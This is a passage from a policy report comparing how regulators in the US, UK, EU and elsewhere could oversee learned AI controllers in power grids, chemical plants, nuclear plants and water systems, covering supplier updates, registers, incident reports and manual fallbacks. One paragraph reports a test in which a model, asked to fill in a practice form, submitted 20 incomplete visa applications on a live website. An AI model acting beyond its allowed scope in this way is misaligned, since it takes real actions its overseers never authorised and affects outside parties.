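| US nuclear licensing | The regulator, for changes that affect safety | Safety analysis | Before use | The owner tests whether the change needs permission |
| British hazardous plants | The operator | Its own safety argument | Before start-up at the most dangerous sites, then by inspection | The operator reviews the argument |
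| North American transmission grid | The utility | Compliance records | After use, by audit | Depends on whether the utility's records register the change |
| EU AI Act | The supplier | Technical documents and tests | Mostly after sale | A substantial modification needs a new assessment |
| Montana's 2025 act | The organisation that deploys the AI | A risk-management policy | None in advance | No specific trigger |

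### Permission before use in nuclear plants

An American nuclear plant's licence rests on a detailed safety analysis. Under a federal rule, 10 CFR 50.59, the owner may change the plant without permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) only if the change passes a list of tests, such as not increasing the likelihood of an accident more than minimally and not making possible a malfunction whose result the analysis didn't cover. If the change fails any test, the owner must apply for a licence amendment and wait for the NRC's decision.

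An owner who wanted to replace the relays in a pressure trip like function (d) with a neural network would almost certainly need an amendment, because the network might miss every demand with one particular cause, which the relays would not do. A learned tool that helps schedule maintenance would probably need no permission.

In September 2024 the NRC, Britain's ONR and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The three regulators want the amount of scrutiny to depend on the consequences of an AI failure and on how autonomously the AI acts. Their advice also covers system architecture, human factors and management of the AI over its whole life. The paper creates no new requirements, so an applicant must still satisfy each country's existing rules.

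Governments have since pressed nuclear regulators to decide faster. In May 2025 the US president ordered the NRC to set an 18-month limit on decisions about new reactors, and British ministers have promised the reforms described in the previous section. Faster decisions on reactors would not solve the problem with learned systems. If a developer retrains a model every three months and a review takes a year, the plant can never use the latest version. Prior approval therefore favours frozen models and conventional equipment.

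### The operator's duty to justify safety

British law puts more of the decision on the operator. In a prosecution under the "reasonably practicable" test, the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. The most hazardous chemical sites must also send the regulator a safety report before they start operating. They must review it at least every five years and whenever a modification could significantly affect the risk of a major accident.

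HSE expects employers to assess the risks of AI that affects health and safety, as they would for other equipment. For column temperature (b), the operator would have to explain why the learned controller does not put too many demands on the shutdown system. A relevant test record and a count of guard interventions would be good evidence, but a supplier's certificate alone would be weak because the controller's failure rate depends on the plant it runs in.

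This approach can deal with new technology without waiting for a new law, but it depends on the operator's competence. A large refinery may employ people who can challenge a supplier's test data, but a small waterworks probably does not and may copy the supplier's argument into its own documents.

OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, requires chemical plants that handle large quantities of dangerous substances to record the technical basis for a change and its effect on safety before they make it. The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the original design specification, such as an identical valve.

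A retrained controller may read the same sensors and meet the same accuracy target as the old version, yet open the steam valve further when the cooling water is warm. If the specification covers only accuracy, the plant could treat the new version as a replacement in kind rather than a change. It would be safer to treat every retraining as a change and base the amount of testing on what the controller can do.

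### Reliability standards and audits on the grid

NERC's standards for the North American transmission grid are mandatory, and in the United States FERC, the federal energy regulator, must approve them. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, which NERC filed with the Department of Energy in April 2024, cites more than 100 standards and over 1,800 registered companies. These companies keep records to show that they comply, and NERC and six regional bodies review the records in full or by sampling.

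The standards mostly regulate results, procedures and records, so a utility can often put a learned system into service without prior approval, though it remains responsible if the system overloads a line. The standards also require certified operators for the tasks that keep the grid reliable in real time. A dispatcher must be certified to choose switching actions, but there is no equivalent certification for a learned system that chooses them in closed loop.

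NERC's cyber-security standards, known as CIP, apply to equipment whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. The switching software in (c) would meet this test if it controlled important breakers, since a line loaded to 140% may sag dangerously after 8 minutes. The next-day forecast in (a) would normally fall outside the standards, although a very bad one could leave the grid short of power the following evening. The standards mainly cover who can reach and alter a system, so the switching software could satisfy all of them and still make bad switching decisions.

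### When the supplier updates the model

Under the standard CIP-010, utilities compare a system with a baseline, a record of its approved configuration, including software versions. They authorise and document changes to that baseline. The consultant Keirsten Brager explains in Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* that a supplier's model update can change how a tool behaves without changing the baseline. For example, the model may run on the supplier's computers while the software on the utility's machines stays the same.

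Brager describes two other changes that may bypass a utility's procedures. A supplier may turn on a new feature in a product that the utility approved two years earlier, or an employee may connect an approved tool to a new source of data. Suppose a dispatcher uses a tool that ranks switching actions, and the supplier updates its model overnight. By morning the ranking is different, but nobody has filed a change request or tested the new version.

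Whether such an update formally counts as a change under CIP-010 depends on where the model runs and how the utility has written its baseline. Either way, the utility should treat the update as a change if it can alter a recommendation that a dispatcher relies on.

A contract can require the supplier to give notice of updates and let the utility keep its current version until it has tested the new one. The utility can check for unannounced updates by running the same recorded cases every night. If an update changes 2% of the tool's answers, 200 independent cases have a 98% chance of including at least one changed answer. If it changes only 0.1%, the chance falls to 18%, so this check can't replace notice from the supplier. The check works best with a deterministic model, because other models can give different answers to the same case without an update.

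Records of what the software did are just as important for auditors. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) cites an expert who says that most utilities couldn't trace an AI system's inputs, actions and reasons afterwards. That is one person's judgement, but it identifies a serious weakness in any regime that relies on audits. Ampyx Cyber suggests that utilities ask whether their logs cover prompts, commands to other software and changes of privilege. The logs should also include the model version, since an investigator can't replay a decision without it.

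### Safety components under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI partly as a product. It treats an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a safety component as one that "fulfils a safety function", or whose failure or malfunction "endangers the health and safety of persons or property".

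An explanatory passage in the Act narrows the definition to components that directly protect infrastructure, people or property and are not needed for the system to function. Its examples are monitoring water pressure and controlling fire alarms in cloud computing centres. Under a narrow reading, a learned system that warns of dangerous line temperatures would be high-risk, while the policy that switches the lines might not be, because switching is part of running the grid. But the second half of the definition supports classifying the policy as high-risk, since a bad switching action can endanger people. A supplier of software for (c) therefore has some room to argue about how the software is classified.

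The next-day forecast (a) would usually fall outside the high-risk category. Column control (b) in a chemical plant is not on the infrastructure list. A learned shutdown system (d) might still be high-risk, because the Act's high-risk category also includes AI safety components of certain regulated products, such as pressure equipment, when those products need an outside assessment.

Under the EU AI Act, the supplier of a high-risk infrastructure system normally assesses it without an independent body. The supplier must manage risks, document the design and test the system before sale, then monitor it in use and report serious incidents to the authorities. It must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning of it. So although the Act requires evidence before use, it is possible that nobody outside the supplier will examine that evidence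 until an incident is investigated.

Sharma and Pursiainen point out that the Act does not forbid full automation. It requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them and, where relevant, to build in limits that the system cannot override. Overseers need competence, training and authority. If an overload leaves only 5 minutes to act, a conventional guard would serve the purpose of the oversight duty better than a stop button that the dispatcher has no time to press.

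A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Changes that the supplier planned and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial, so suppliers can use such plans to retrain a system without repeating the assessment each time. For instance, the supplier of a pressure monitor could specify in advance the data it will add, the tests each version must pass and the operating range that will stay fixed. A utility that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the supplier's duties. A grid company that retrains a purchased model on its own data might therefore become legally responsible for the whole assessment.

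The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for the duties on high-risk infrastructure systems to take effect. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. A buyer should check the date in the amended text before signing a contract, and can ask for the documents and logs whatever the date is.

### Laws and guidelines for AI in infrastructure

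A 2025 Montana law that mainly protects the right to own and use computing resources also has a section on AI systems that wholly or partly control critical infrastructure. After deploying such a system, an organisation must write a reasonable risk-management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as the one from NIST, the US standards institute. This reverses the order in nuclear licensing, and the law doesn't require anyone to approve the policy.

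A general framework gives little help with questions such as whether a dispatcher has time to take over. NIST has started work on a more specific version. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlines a profile of the framework that would cover business computers as well as industrial control systems. If the finished profile contains concrete tests, laws that refer to NIST's framework could become stricter without an amendment.

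Japan has voluntary guidelines for AI in plant safety, which three government bodies first issued in 2020. They distinguish the quality of the result in use, the quality of the AI's output, and the internal quality of its data and model. Suppose a model predicts the thickness of a corroding pipe's wall. The plant wants to prevent leaks, so the model must rarely overestimate the thickness, and its training data must include badly corroded pipes. The guidelines give a plant owner and a supplier a shared way to connect a safety goal to a data set, much like the safety cases described earlier, but they do not authorize either of them to let the model operate a valve.

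In September 2025, China's economic planning and energy agencies set a goal of having at least five specialised large models in deep use across the energy industry by 2027. Separate rules require utilities to isolate power-control networks from business networks, which makes it harder to let a cloud-based model operate breakers. The government sets the adoption targets, owns the main grid companies and supervises their safety. A target for the number of models could make the people who should be willing to reject one more reluctant to do so.

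### New York's inventory of utility AI

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to describe every use of AI in their operations, with first reports due by 16 November. The order opened an inquiry and contains no findings on the safety of any particular utility's systems, although Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* calls it an audit.

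The utilities must also disclose their AI policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with commonly accepted governance frameworks. After that, they will report twice a year. They must state what kind of model they use, such as classical machine learning or generative AI, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026).

The commission worries about false outputs, bias, lack of transparency, privacy, configuration errors, cyber attacks and software that works only in a narrow range of conditions. The known uses are mostly less critical than line switching. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) lists facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service. The New York Power Authority has used AI on drone data to help manage vegetation near its lines, and Consolidated Edison uses it to find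 equipment that may be about to fail.

The commission's definition of AI includes any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. This could include an old statistical forecast or a conventional optimiser, so the inventories may be long. Model type will help to sort them, but the criticality of the function and the system's authority matter more, because a chatbot that answers billing questions and a language-model agent that can open breakers are both generative AI. To judge the risk, a regulator should also ask whether each system is advisory or closed-loop, what takes over when it fails, and which supplier can change it.

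### Risks that fall between regulators

**Suppliers.** NERC's standards apply to owners, operators and users of the high-voltage grid. A company that hosts a model in the cloud is usually none of these, so the utility has to pass the requirements on to it by contract. A large utility may be able to insist on notice before updates, but a small one may have to accept the supplier's standard terms.

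The US government has started to seek incident reports directly from AI developers. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic asked one of its models to fill in a practice government form, and the model instead submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live website. Anthropic reported this to the government. In October 2026 a White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and put a senior defence official in charge of designing a reporting process. These reports may give officials early warning of a flaw in a model, but a waterworks that uses the model also needs that warning.

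Another proposal is to bring AI companies into the US government's system for critical infrastructure. ARI argues for a new AI sector, partly because existing frameworks do not adequately manage risks that affect the whole sector. Finding an agency to lead it would be difficult. A former official told CyberScoop that attempts to create a space sector had been as complicated as "trying to find an owner", since the whole government must agree on the lead agency. A new programme lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. This could be quicker, but sector membership mainly improves coordination and does not by itself give anyone the power to block an update.

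European financial regulation offers a stronger precedent. Since 2025, EU supervisors have been able to oversee technology suppliers they designate as critical to banks and insurers. With a similar power over suppliers to infrastructure, one regulator could examine a shared model once. At present, every utility has to ask its supplier for the same information.

Supervision is weak in some sectors. NERC does not oversee local electricity distribution, which in the United States falls mostly to state regulators. American drinking-water systems have no equivalent of NERC. Those that serve more than 3,300 people must assess their risks and prepare emergency plans, but these duties are much less demanding than audited operating standards. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cyber security in their inspections of water systems, then withdrew the instruction after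 states and water associations challenged it in court. A learned controller for chlorine dosing could therefore receive less outside scrutiny than one that supervises a transmission line, even though a dosing mistake could make people ill.

**Shared models.** Suppose five companies each own four of the 20 solar sites in the earlier example. Each company can lose at most 600 MW, well within the grid's reserve, so no company assessing only its own sites would find that a fault shared by all 20 could cause a loss larger than the reserve. The supplier has the full list of sites but may not know the size of the reserve. The grid operator does, but may not know which controller each site uses.

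### Registers and incident reports

A register of deployed models would close this gap. It should list each system's model and version, its function, the equipment it controls, whether it is advisory or closed-loop, and its fallback. A grid operator could then add up the megawatts that depend on one model. But a public register might help an attacker find the most valuable target, so the details should go only to regulators and grid operators. The EU AI Act takes a similar precaution by requiring high-risk infrastructure systems to be registered nationally instead of in the main EU database.

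Registers go out of date quickly if models change. New York's reports will arrive every six months, and a supplier could release several versions in that time. It would be better for the supplier to send notice of version changes automatically and for the twice-yearly report to cover changes of use.

Incident reports reveal failures that no test predicted. If 20 owners each have one strange shutdown, each may blame its own sensors, but someone who receives all 20 reports can see that the shutdowns followed the same update. To be useful, the reports have to include near misses, such as a dangerous command that a guard stopped. Companies may be reluctant to report these if every report can lead to a fine. Aviation authorities have long given some protection to people who report honest mistakes, and infrastructure regulators could do the same without protecting owners who ignore a known fault.

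### Limits on concentration and required manual capability

Once a register exists, a grid operator could enforce the cap suggested earlier, so that the sites relying on one model together never supply more than the grid's reserve. The cap should apply to the underlying model and the update channel, since two brands may sell the same controller. It should also be stricter for closed-loop use than for advice. A cap that is too tight would make owners buy worse controllers or split their testing budget, so the cap should be higher where each site has a well-designed conventional fallback.

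Regulators could also require owners to show that they can operate without the learned system. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026) cites a SANS Institute survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. The figure is not specific to learned systems, and some of the other organisations might manage partial manual operation, but it suggests that many plans to return to manual control would fail in a long outage.

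Keeping staff who can run a function by hand can be expensive. Covering one desk for 48 hours takes four 12-hour shifts, so if manual operation needs two extra people per shift, the company has to fill eight extra shifts at short notice. For some functions manual operation is impossible, since nobody can do a protection relay's job by hand. A rule should therefore require a working fallback for each function and let the owner choose conventional equipment instead of an operator. Where the fallback is an operator, the regulator should ask for an unannounced exercise rather than accept a written plan.

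The survey figure comes from *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a report by the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group whose members sell security products for control systems. The report draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration. It argues that US policy on AI security should make the ability to keep operating a central aim. The group has a commercial interest in more security spending, but a tested fallback would help against a faulty update as well as an attack.

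Pendleton and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in December 2026, want governments and companies to take such measures before AI becomes too deeply embedded. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyber threats they still struggle with. They propose managing AI in critical infrastructure with established methods for reducing the risk of new technology. Their proposals are meant for all branches of federal and state government, businesses and non-governmental bodies. They believe that current investment in AI is large enough to pay for making it more resilient.

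Their argument about timing is strongest for choices that are hard to reverse. A utility can add a log or a register entry later at moderate cost, but it can't quickly replace retired operators or a scrapped conventional control system. Rules that preserve fallbacks are therefore more urgent than detailed rules on model design, which may be out of date within a few years.

### The cost of slow approval

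Delay can also harm people. A better forecast may prevent a power cut, and a new version of a controller may correct a dangerous fault in the old one. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence by Electric Utilities* (Slate, Parisot and colleagues, 2024) describes a vast and largely untapped potential for AI to speed up the move to clean energy. NERC suggested that AI could help with a shortage of skilled staff by letting less experienced operators do the work of senior ones, but those operators would be less able to take over if the AI failed.

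Suppose an update to the 20 solar sites would prevent £50,000 of losses a month, and reviewing it takes six months. The delay costs £300,000. If the review has a 1% chance of catching a fault that would otherwise disconnect all 20 sites and cost customers £36 million, it prevents an average loss of £360,000, slightly more than the delay costs. At a single site, the delay costs £15,000 and the fault would cost the owner £15,000 in lost sales, so the review saves only £150 on average. Shortening the review to one month would cut the cost of delay by five-sixths in both cases.

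Slow approval can also lead owners to keep using a model after it has drifted, describe a closed-loop system as advisory, or avoid reporting an update. American nuclear plants kept analogue controls for decades, partly because their owners found the licensing of digital replacements slow and uncertain. Some of that equipment was dependable and easy to verify, but spare parts became harder to find.

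These costs are a good reason not to review every retraining in the same way, but a much weaker reason to have no review at all, because a regulator can base the decision to review on what has changed. One possible scheme is below.

| Change | Check before use | Check after use |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained demand forecast that planners review | Owner tests it on past days, including extreme ones | Regulator samples the records |
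| Retrained column controller with an unchanged guard | Owner repeats an agreed set of tests | Owner reports guard interventions |
| Move from advisory to closed-loop use, or a wider operating range | Independent reviewer approves | Owner reports interventions and fallbacks |
| New version at sites whose combined output exceeds the grid's reserve | Grid operator approves a staggered release | Supplier reports faults to every owner |
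| Change to a guard or a safety function | Full reassessment under the relevant standard | Regular tests and inspection |

The US Food and Drug Administration already uses part of this approach for medical devices. It lets manufacturers submit a plan for future changes to an AI device, along with the tests each new version must pass. Once the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A plant regulator could do the same for the column controller if the guard, the operating range and the acceptance tests stay fixed.

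Urgent security updates need an exception. An owner could install one immediately at a few sites and either limit the learned system there to an advisory role or switch to the fallback, then restore closed-loop use after repeating the agreed tests. This would fix the security weakness without putting an untested controller in charge.
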